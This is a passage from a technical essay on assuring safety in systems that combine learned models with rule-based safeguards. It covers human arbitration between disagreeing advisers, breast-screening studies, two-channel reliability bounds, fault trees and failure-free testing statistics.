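The result may look worse than it is. The team made conflict unrelated to accuracy, so ignoring it was the right response, although the participants could not have known this because they received no feedback. Each group of cars also included only eight with a wrong recommendation, so individual cars could have affected the rates considerably.

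Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI models, each 70% accurate. The tasks were to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. Participants made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the advice. When five models split four to one, their advice improved accuracy in all three tasks, but when they split three to two, it brought no significant improvement in any.

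People often gave up a right answer when all their advisers agreed on a wrong one. In the income task with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it in 21% of cases when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented. When a model and a rule disagree, the person doesn't face unanimous advice, but also has no majority to follow.

People don't necessarily make good use of correct advice either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answering questions with the help of two AI agents more often failed to adopt a correct suggestion when the agents disagreed. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, using an aid that was right 93% of the time. They also did worse than a statistically ideal combination of their own judgement and the aid's would have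 done.

None of these experiments tested how trained operators decide when a learned model and an alarm limit disagree. An operator knows what the limit means and may know its history of false alarms, which should make the disagreement easier to interpret than one between two opaque recommendations. That knowledge might also lead the operator to trust the limit every time.

### Human arbitration in breast screening

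There are larger studies of trained professionals in breast screening. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and arbitrators settle disagreements about whether to recall the woman for further tests. If an AI system replaces one reader, the arbitrators must choose between a model and a clinician rather than between a model and a rule, but the task resembles a referral in other ways.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared the original pairing of two human readers with a pairing of one human reader and Google's AI system. The study covered 45,602 women after exclusions, using past mammograms and more than three years of follow-up from two screening centres. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases drawn from both arrangements. After arbitration, the two arrangements performed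 about equally well.

Replacing the second reader raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number more than doubled. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports similar results, with 60.3% more arbitration readings and 32.1% less reader time overall. A plant that adds a model to its alarm limits would not get the same saving, because the limits take up no one's time.

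The arbitrators removed most of the AI's false alarms, correctly overruling it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it recommended recalling a woman without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or later developed a detectable one. Most of these were cancers that the original screening had missed. At least one of the two readers in the AI arrangement had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% remained flagged after arbitration, not much more than the 5.9% with two human readers. Arbitration thus removed most of the AI's potential benefit for early detection.

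Not all 93 decisions were clearly mistakes. Among the 84 women whose cancer location was recorded, the AI had failed to mark the right place in 36. A reader who checked the marked area in those cases would have been right to find no cancer there. In 24 others, however, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else.

Arbitrators may also trust a colleague more than a model. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which screened nearly 55,000 women, radiologists met to discuss every woman whom a reader or the AI had flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that AI-initiated recalls led to a cancer diagnosis more often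 than those initiated by a single radiologist. One would expect this if the radiologists demanded stronger evidence for the AI's flags, but it doesn't establish how many cancers they dismissed.

Suspicion of an AI can help people correct its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings that came at random from an AI system or another radiologist. The odds of correcting a wrong reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Reviewers also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading (19.1%, against 13.6% when they did not). Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a radiologist), because the AI raised more false alarms than the reviewers could remove. The reviewers also dismissed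 13 of its correct findings.

Conditions at a plant may be harder than those in Warren and colleagues' study. About 7% of the study's arbitration cases involved a cancer, whereas fewer than 1% of the referrals in the example are real faults. The arbitrators also worked in pairs, and no patient was waiting for their answer.

### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

Sometimes a person has no time to weigh two sources. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works by fixed rules, without machine learning. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, the systems coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

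The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, the controller repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

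The controller did not know which instructions TCAS had issued. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had put part of his warning equipment and the main telephone lines out of service. The BFU counted his late detection of the conflict and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow him instead of TCAS among the immediate causes. It also found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators and airlines had for years left open which instruction should take precedence, so the crew had to decide within a few seconds.

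TCAS was the better source to follow because it coordinated the two aircraft and had more recent information about their positions. A rule that human instructions always take priority would also have settled the question beforehand, but it would have led to the same collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it.

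A plant can have the same problem. If the interlock closes the feed valve while a supervisor tells the operator to keep the reactor running, the operator should not have to work out which has priority. Everyone who might give or receive an instruction has to know the order of precedence, so writing it into the arbiter alone is not enough.

### Designing a referral that a person can use

A referral should present both outputs with the grounds for each. For the clogged cooling line, "model: alarm; limits: normal" tells the operator too little. The operator needs to know which readings have departed from their usual pattern and for how long, how close each is to its limit, and whether the two components share a sensor. If the grounds are wrong, the person deciding may have no good reason to accept a flag, as happened to the arbitrators with the misplaced markings in Warren and colleagues' study.

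Giving people the grounds for a recommendation can also persuade them without helping them find errors. In the experiment with used cars, written explanations raised the acceptance of correct recommendations from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no measurable effect on how often people overrode wrong ones. One remedy is to let the operator examine the plant and record a judgement before seeing which component raised the alarm. The tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' calculation worked independently in this way. They confirmed correct AI answers twice as often as people who were shown the AI's advice adopted them, but they were much worse at rejecting wrong answers. The remedy therefore suits plants where a missed fault is far worse than an unnecessary check.

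New evidence helps the operator more than a better display does. Mishra and colleagues suggest that their participants learned how the AI had reached its answer but nothing new about the car. As in the audits of agreement, the operator needs evidence that the components did not use, such as a flow measurement from a portable meter.

New evidence can mislead too. The arbitrators in the screening study could compare the mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. Earlier images existed for three quarters of the 93 cancers that they wrongly dismissed, and the readers said that these images had changed their decision in about two thirds of such cases. An unchanged image may have wrongly reassured them. The person deciding therefore needs to know what a check can rule out. For example, a single normal flow reading does not rule out an intermittent blockage.

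The deadline should follow from the process, as the switching distance did for the car. If a fault would damage the reactor after 70 minutes and reducing the feed takes 10 minutes to have an effect, the operator has an hour to decide, including any time the referral spends in the queue. The jammed valve leaves no time for a decision. Referring it anyway would make the operator responsible for an outcome that nobody could have changed, which is one of the strongest objections to human oversight as a safety measure.

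Responsibility should also lie with a named person. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each member assumed another had checked. In other experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but just following a procedure did not have the same effect.

In the earlier table, the results depend heavily on the default action if nobody answers in time. At three referrals an hour, doing nothing misses 10.9 faults, while reducing the feed misses 2.5 but causes about 1,100 more needless reductions. As with automatic action on agreement, reducing the feed by default is reasonable only if a mistaken reduction does little harm. If designers don't specify a default and the system waits for an answer, the default is in effect to do nothing.

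The last requirement is a record of each referral, the person's answer and what turned out to be true. Without this record, operators cannot learn whether to trust the model or the limits more in a given situation, and managers cannot tell whether referral is better than an automatic policy. Warren and colleagues propose this kind of feedback to help readers interpret the AI's findings.

Records of real faults accumulate slowly, however. A single machine with hourly assessments would take eleven years to supply the 23 real faults in the example, and if an operator caught 21 of them, the true detection rate could still lie between about 72% and 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Plants can learn faster by adding simulated faults, for which the correct answers are known, to the referrals. This also gives operators practice with rare cases, and Stein reports that training with deliberate automation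 failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, though it does not eliminate the bias. The simulated cases have to look like real ones and arrive during ordinary shifts, or the plant will measure how well its operators do when they know they are being tested.

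## How is the rule-based part assured, and how much can be claimed from it?

Most of the systems described so far use rules as the last safeguard, such as the reactor's interlock or the car's emergency braking. Engineers have much more experience assuring such rules than assuring trained models. But the evidence for the rules still has gaps, especially when a rule gets its inputs from a model.

### From a hazard to a working rule

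Work on the interlock begins with *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the plant could cause harm. In HAZOP, an established method, analysts consider what might happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. If the cooling water were absent, for example, the reactor would overheat and the pressure would then rise too high.

Each hazard leads to a *requirement* about the plant, for example that the pressure in the reactor must stay below 10 bar. A *specification* then states what the interlock has to do. When at least two of the three sensors read above 8 bar, it closes the feed valve. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide the checks that follow into three tasks:

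- *Intent*: the specification must be enough to meet the requirement. Suppose the sensors may read 0.2 bar too low, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second, and the interlock needs 2.5 seconds to stop the rise. The pressure then peaks at 8 + 0.2 + 1.25 = 9.45 bar, which is low enough.
- *Correctness*: the wiring and code must do what the specification states.
- *Innocuity*: anything else in the interlock must do no harm. For example, a function that lets technicians disable a sensor during calibration must not leave it disabled afterwards.

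Engineers have several methods for these tasks, and each leaves something open.

| Method | What it can establish about the interlock | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Review by other engineers | The specification makes sense to people who know the plant | Mistakes that the reviewers share |
| Static analysis (software that examines code without running it) | The program never divides by zero or reads the wrong part of memory | Whether the program does its job |
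| Formal proof | The command to close always follows when two sensors exceed 8 bar | Whether 8 bar is the right limit |
| Testing | The real equipment trips in the situations tested | All other situations |
| Timing analysis | The program always finishes within its time limit | Whether its answer is right |

Testing alone supports only modest claims. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n hours without failure at about 50%. Aircraft makers need failure rates of about one in a billion hours, or around 115,000 years.

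Engineers can conclude more from the same test if they know the system's design. If they are already 95% confident that the system contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A simple interlock therefore has an advantage over a trained model with the same test record, because engineers can examine the interlock's design.

### A correct program for the wrong rule

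Kobayashi and colleagues provide a good example of what a formal proof involves. They used Event-B, a mathematical notation for systems that change step by step, to model the car that must stop on the hard shoulder. The first version of the model treats the whole control system as one unit and requires the remaining distance always to be at least v² / (2b), the distance the car needs to brake to a stop from speed v at rate b. The second version separates the learned controller, the safe controller and the decision module. The third adds the safe controller's manoeuvre, which is to hold the car's speed for a calculated time and then brake.

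For each version, a software tool listed the statements the team had to prove, such as that the distance condition still holds after every possible step. The team found the rule for switching, with its two-cycle prediction, by working out what these proofs needed. They had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly.

The learned controller in this model can do anything within the car's physical abilities and the speed limit. But the proof assumes that the other vehicles hold constant speeds, that the brakes deliver the planned deceleration and that the car knows its position exactly. If one of these assumptions is false on a real road, the car may overrun its stopping point even though the proof remains valid.

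Engineers can in principle check code against a specification with perfect accuracy, but they can't check the specification against the world that way, so they have to support it with measurements, experiments, experience from similar plants and the judgement of people who know the process. In the interlock example, they need evidence that the pressure can't rise faster than 0.5 bar a second. If it can rise by 1 bar a second, the peak is 10.7 bar, and even a perfectly programmed interlock lets the reactor exceed its limit.

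A monitor on American Airlines flight 903 had this kind of problem. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that the monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data links had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset of the link, which blanked the displays.

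The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, because implausible data were a poor sign of a failed link and a false alarm could be so dangerous.

### Proved rules with learned inputs

Suppose the car's braking rule gets its distances from a neural network that analyses camera images. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the rule will fail to brake for at least one in 1,000, even if it has been proved correct. The planner that steers the car probably uses the same network, so it won't account for the obstacle either. In that case, the rule protects against bad planning but adds no protection when perception fails.

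Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if engineers can assure its safety rule and the rule doesn't use machine learning to perceive the surroundings or choose an action. A drone that must stay inside a permitted area can meet this standard because a conventional navigation system supplies its position. A car whose braking rule depends on machine learning to perceive the road is *unassuredly guarded*. A plant alarm has the same dependence if its limit applies to a temperature that a model estimates rather than one that a probe measures.

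At a plant, installing a separate probe for the alarm limit may be enough. A car needs both a separate sensor and another way to interpret its data, such as the laser-based check in Perception Simplex. Using the same sensor with different software is cheaper, but dirt on the lens would still affect both programs.

The second detector can also have an easier job. The planner needs cyclists distinguished from pedestrians to predict where each will go, while the safety rule only needs solid objects detected so that it can keep the car out of a generous box around each one. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that although this simpler picture may seem more trustworthy, credible evidence for it is hard to produce.

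Simple detection also makes the response cruder. In one of their examples, the main system recognises an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. They suggest adding a middle layer with its own learned perception, which might change lanes early as a precaution. Similarly, nuclear plants have a limitation system designed to keep the reactor within safe bounds before the shutdown system is needed. The middle layer makes emergency braking rarer, but the strongest evidence still concerns the emergency system.

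Another remedy is to allow for errors in the model's output. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest adding the perceived position to their equations as a separate quantity and calculating a safety margin from the largest possible difference between the perceived and true positions. The proof would then cover perception errors up to that size. However, the maximum error must be established separately. If tests show that 99.9% of the network's errors are below 2 m, a 2 m margin leaves one case in 1,000 outside the proof, and no margin helps with objects that the network misses.

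Sometimes it is easier to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need the sophisticated perception it would need among cars and pedestrians. Designers can also provide several simple detectors for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. The component that recognises the current conditions must then be dependable too, since it could select the wrong detector.

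### When the arbiter or the fallback fails

Fenn and colleagues list guidewords for software hazards that suit an arbiter well. An output may be missing, unnecessary, early, late or wrong in value. In a Simplex design, a missing output could mean the switch is stuck on the learned controller because a relay has jammed or the decision module's program has frozen. Designers can make the learned controller's permission expire unless the decision module renews it every cycle. If the module then freezes, the safe controller takes over. This doesn't help if the module keeps renewing the permission by mistake.

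A correct decision can also come too late. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) studies monitors for learned controllers that come with a *certificate*, a function meant to prove which states are safe. The certificate may itself be a neural network, so it needs checking. Checking it everywhere with a simple grid of 100 points along each of six dimensions would take a trillion tests. The paper's monitor checks only the region that the system could reach in the near future.

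The guarantee then depends on timing. Each check must finish before the next observation. It must also look far enough ahead to cover the time the system needs to reach safety plus two observation intervals, one while the check runs and another before the next result arrives. The car from the earlier example needs about 3.8 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so with an observation every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 4.0 seconds ahead. If one check takes 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 m further than planned before it gets the result.

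Engineers need to know the longest time a check can take, which the average may hide. In robot tests by Jäger and colleagues, the slowest check took more than 100 times as long as the average. The longest time is harder to establish when the arbiter and the neural network share a processor, because a burst of work in the network can delay the arbiter. A failure of the shared processor or its power supply would also stop both.

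The arbiter can also choose the wrong source. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby describe the incident, two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the system chose whichever it judged healthier to send the commands. Both had known faults, and the one it chose calculated the right commands but couldn't send them.

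A separate device measured the low fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed, possibly to avoid false alarms. The rule for judging health therefore prevented both the backup computer and the independent warning from working. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and would probably have caused few false alarms.

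A fallback that the system rarely uses can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup valve develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If staff test it every year and repair any fault, it will be out of order about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.4%. If the only tests are real emergencies, which occur at random about once every ten years, the valve will be out of order in about half of them. The tests need to include the arbiter's switch as well as the valve, or a stuck switch will remain hidden.

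A working fallback may still take over in a state it cannot handle. A plant's old controller may have run for 20 years without trouble, but only from conditions it had created itself. A learned controller might run the reactor hotter and faster, then hand it over near the limit. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, therefore require evidence for three claims when an old controller serves as the fallback: the monitor switches before the system becomes unsafe, the old controller can keep it safe from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller. A long operating record supports the second claim only if it includes handovers near the limit.

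### A simple channel that may be perfect

Normally, when two components can each make the plant safe, the chance that both fail depends on the covariance of their failures, which is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one component is simple enough that it may have no faults. The idea came from work in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down, and it was more credible to claim that its design had no faults.

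Call the complex component channel A and the simple one channel B. Either can bring the plant to a safe state. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If A works, the plant is safe. If B is perfect, the plant is also safe. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

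chance of system failure ≤ chance that A fails and B is imperfect = pA × pB.

If both figures are 0.01, the chance of system failure is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 demands.

The multiplication is valid because pB is the probability that B has a fault, not the probability that it fails on a particular demand. Whether B has a fault is settled before the demand arrives. If pA is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't make A any more likely to fail this time. The calculation also assumes the worst about a faulty B, that it fails whenever A does. By contrast, if A and B each failed on 1% of demands, they could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of demands, depending on how much their failures overlapped.

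Suppose one of 100 interlocks designed by equally careful teams has a fault. When paired with channel A, the other 99 never let the system fail, but the faulty one may let it fail on one demand in 100. The average failure rate is one in 10,000 demands, but no plant has that rate. If a company installs one design at 100 plants, either all of them have the fault or none do. The average is therefore useful for deciding whether to accept a design, but a plant can't expect to observe it in its own records.

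The result requires each channel to be able to keep the system safe on its own, and the channels to share very little equipment. Suppose both channels close the same feed valve, which sticks on 2% of demands, as in the earlier example. The system then fails on at least 2% of demands, 200 times the calculated limit. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of the basic calculation, so engineers have to add them. A "perfect" channel is one that never fails dangerously in operation, so proving that it meets its specification is not enough if the specification may be wrong. A rule that depends on a learned perception model cannot plausibly be perfect, because the model will make errors.

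Channel A, however, can be a trained model, because the derivation uses nothing about it except its failure probability. That probability must apply to the real demands at the plant. To support a figure of 0.01, the model must detect about 300 typical faults without a miss, as calculated earlier.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for channel B, depending on how thorough the analysis is and how simple the design is. These values are judgements, not measured frequencies. One dangerous failure in a test disproves perfection, and the team then has to replace the channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel. For example, if a sound channel B might still fail once in a million demands, the limit in the calculation rises only from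 0.0001 to about 0.000101.

### Doubts about the figures, and needless trips

In practice, assessors are unsure of both probabilities, and their doubts about one may be connected to their doubts about the other. Suppose there is an even chance that the designers misunderstood the hazard. If they understood it, pA and pB are both 0.002, and if they didn't, both are 0.018. Each averages 0.01, but their product averages 0.000164 instead of the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two averages.

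Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to add a term C, the probability that a shared problem makes both channels useless:

chance of system failure ≤ C + pA × pB.

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C in well-designed systems, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use for common-cause faults. With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01, the total is 0.00002. Improving both channels to 0.0001 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about 0.00001 because of C. For a plant with less evidence about shared mistakes, C might have to be 0.001, ten times the product in the example where pA and pB are both 0.01.

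A different method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, doesn't require the doubts to be independent. If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 0.01 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01, they can be at least 85% confident that the chance of system failure is below 0.0001. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The method doesn't give an average failure probability because it doesn't limit how bad the system could be in the remaining 15% of cases.

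Either channel can shut the plant down, so each also adds needless shutdowns. With the 2% false-alarm rate from the earlier example and one assessment an hour, the model would trip the reactor about 175 times a year. To serve as channel A, it would need a much stricter alert threshold, which would raise pA. The simple channel adds fewer needless trips on average. If there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that would cause two needless trips a year, the expected number is 0.02 a year.

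An aircraft in flight can't safely shut down, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the result to a monitor that checks a continuously operating controller. If the controller breaks a safety requirement once in 1,000 hours and there is a 0.001 chance that the monitor is imperfect, undetected violations average at most one in a million hours, plus any that come from shared sensors. Another system must still take over after each alarm. If a false alarm is as dangerous as it was on flight 903, there must also be very strong evidence that the monitor won't raise one.

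### Can safety rest on the conventional parts alone?

Winther and Fredriksen argue that research focuses too much on "safe AI" and too little on the "safe use of AI". Testing can't provide enough evidence for a safety-critical model, so developers who want to assure it have to understand or restrict it, which tends to make it less capable. People usually want AI for better performance, and something else can often provide the safety. If it does, the model can remain a black box and even keep learning in operation.

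Winther and Fredriksen prefer a design in which the plant already has an independent safety function. The old controller stays in place when the AI is added, and a monitor returns control to it if the AI performs badly. An AI failure then causes interruptions, which they treat as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Where there is no independent safety function, the monitor and the old controller have to ensure safety themselves. Winther and Fredriksen think this can work if the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time.

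Reliability still affects safety, because the accident rate rises with the number of demands on the interlock. Even in the preferred design, the safety claim therefore needs a limit on how often the AI and the monitor let the plant reach the trip point.

The nuclear industry offers some of the best conditions for this approach. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) discusses a learned controller for tank level, with limited inputs and outputs and conventional safety systems behind it. In such designs, the safety claim may rest on the conventional systems. Bye contrasts AI that is right 94% of the time with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires.

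Bloomfield and Rushby also aim to place as little trust as possible in learned parts. Their *dependability perspective* relies on understanding how critical components work, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They contrast it with a *trustworthiness perspective*, where the aim is to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. In the two-channel calculation, the strictest form of the dependability perspective gives the model no credit, so pA is 1. The limit on the probability of system failure then rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, and only better evidence for the simple channel can reduce it.

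The main objection is that some perception tasks have no adequate rule-based substitute. Winther and Fredriksen propose that a car could keep its lane by following a cable under the road and avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and simple rules. But a cable helps only on roads that have one, and it can't indicate when roadworks have closed the lane. They concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option and name autonomous driving as an example.

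Bloomfield and Rushby similarly concede that many systems need learned perception even in their safety rules, so both perspectives are necessary. Emergency braking for obstacles ahead covers only some of the dangers on the road, and one study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The cause of an emergency may hardly matter when choosing a response in the last second, because a car can then only brake or swerve, but the car still has to detect the danger in time.

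The answer can therefore differ between hazards in the same system. For excess pressure in the reactor, engineers can leave the model out of the safety claim and rely on sensors, an interlock and a valve that they know how to assure. When a child is about to run out from between parked cars, a laser scanner may detect nothing in the road until it is too late to stop. If the car relies on a learned detector to recognise the child on the pavement so that it can slow down earlier, the safety claim has to include that detector's miss rate.

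## How is the whole system tested, and does the result survive retraining?

Before engineers can use a detector's miss rate in a safety claim, they need to know how low it has to be. They usually start from a target for the whole system, divide it among the parts, and test whether the parts and the whole meet their targets. They may have to repeat much of this work each time someone retrains an ML component.

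### Dividing a target among the parts

A *fault tree* starts from an accident and traces back to the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough to cause the accident, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If several events have to happen together, its probability is the product of theirs, as long as the events are independent.

Suppose the reactor's cooling line clogs once a year, the interlock fails on 1% of demands, and the owner accepts one accident from clogging in 10,000 years. The early-warning system may then fail on at most 1% of clogs. Engineers might allow 0.5% for clogs that the model and the limits both miss, 0.1% for alarms that the arbiter loses, and 0.4% for operators responding too late. With the miss rates from the earlier example (5% and 20%), the model and the limits would both miss 1% of faults even if their errors were independent, which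 leaves no allowance for the arbiter or the operator. The owner would need a better model, better limits or a more dependable interlock.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the hazards with a HAZOP study, then writing out the chain of events from each cause to its consequence and building the fault tree from those chains. If the model can't meet its share of the target, developers retrain and reassess it, or improve other parts until the total risk is tolerable.

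The arbiter's 0.1% is the hardest share to support because the arbiter is conventional software. For such software, recommended practice in aviation, like IEC 61508, relies on rigorous development instead of a failure probability, so software errors don't appear in the fault tree. A trained model's errors are easier to include because testers can measure how often the model is wrong.

### From one image to one sign

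*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through such a calculation for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxies, a neural network searches camera images for "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft approaches one. Pai analyses only this alert, not the automatic braking. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, limited to one in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to confirm a sign during a taxi operation.

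The network examines 12 images on each approach, and a simple rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of missing the sign = sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be good enough.

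A lower threshold lets the network miss more images but makes it easier for wrong detections to trigger an alert. The network could miss about 17% of images if the rule needed 5 detections, but only about 8% if it needed 7. Pai leaves false alerts to later work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The calculation treats misses as independent, but successive images of the same sign are very similar. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera on 1% of approaches, and the network then misses 90% of the images. If it misses about 9% of images on all other approaches, its average miss rate is still about 10%. But the system fails on nearly every dazzled approach, so it misses about one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

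Pai knows that the images are not independent, and defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements but not to verify them. Testers have to use realistic image sequences and check the target for whole signs as well as the one for single images. I think the whole-sign check matters far more, because the dazzled network would pass the single-image check.

Pai also calculates that testers need 26,393 independent images to measure the rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger error. Twelve frames from one approach aren't independent of each other, so testers need many approaches too.

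### Testing without a failure

A system that fails on a fraction p of demands has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n independent demands without failing. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If testers see no failures in n demands, they can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails on less than about 3/n of demands. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, and Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure.

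A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 10,000 demands, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If it fails once in 100,000, the chance is 74%. After a single failure, testers can still make the same claim if they leave the system unchanged and see no second failure in about 47,000 demands in total. If they repair the fault, they have a new system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

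The demands must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. Engineers call these proportions the *operational profile*. Dong and colleagues use it to define the probability of misclassification per random input, a counterpart for classifiers to the probability of failure on demand.

A test with the wrong profile can be misleading. In the earlier example, the model and the rule both missed 12.6% of start-up faults but only 0.1% of the others, or 2.6% of faults overall. If start-up faults made up only 5% of the test cases, instead of 20% as in real use, the test would show an overall miss rate of about 0.7%. Adding more test cases in the same proportions would not correct this error.

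### Cases that ordinary operation rarely supplies

In the example with 100,000 assessments, the rule alone detects only 4 real faults. At one assessment an hour, that is about one every three years, so an error in that branch of the arbiter could stay hidden for a long time. Rather than wait for such a case, testers can feed the arbiter invented outputs. The invented outputs should cover all four combinations of alarm and silence, as well as outputs that arrive late, are missing or change while the arbiter is responding. This tests the arbiter's logic, but finding out how often each combination occurs requires running both components on the same plant data.

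Simulation can produce faults that seldom occur in a real plant or vehicle. It can also reveal problems that a test on recorded images misses, because a small steering error changes what the camera records next. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which simulation exposed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They also warn of the gap between simulators and the real world. The wheeled robot that strayed 11.4 m from its path is an example of that gap.

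In *fault injection*, testers add faults such as fog, image noise or a dead sensor. If the system handles 95 of 100 injected faults, the 95% applies only to that mix of faults. For example, a system that handles all fog but no frozen images would score 95% if 5 of the 100 faults were frozen images and the rest were fog, but 50% if 50 were frozen images.

Tests of the fallback should cover the whole sequence from the fault to the safe state. For the car driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle, testers could freeze the learned controller's camera image at 60, 50 and 46 m from the obstacle and measure where the brakes take hold, which must be at least 33.3 m from it. They should repeat this with a heavily loaded processor and with the learned controller commanding full acceleration. They should also hold the car close to the switching threshold to check that control doesn't keep switching between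 the learned controller and the fallback.

### What a monitor is worth

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a model with a monitor. Each compares average scores over a set of test cases:

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety score with a perfect model minus the score with the real model and its monitor.
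- *Availability cost* is the score for completing the task without the monitor minus the score with it.

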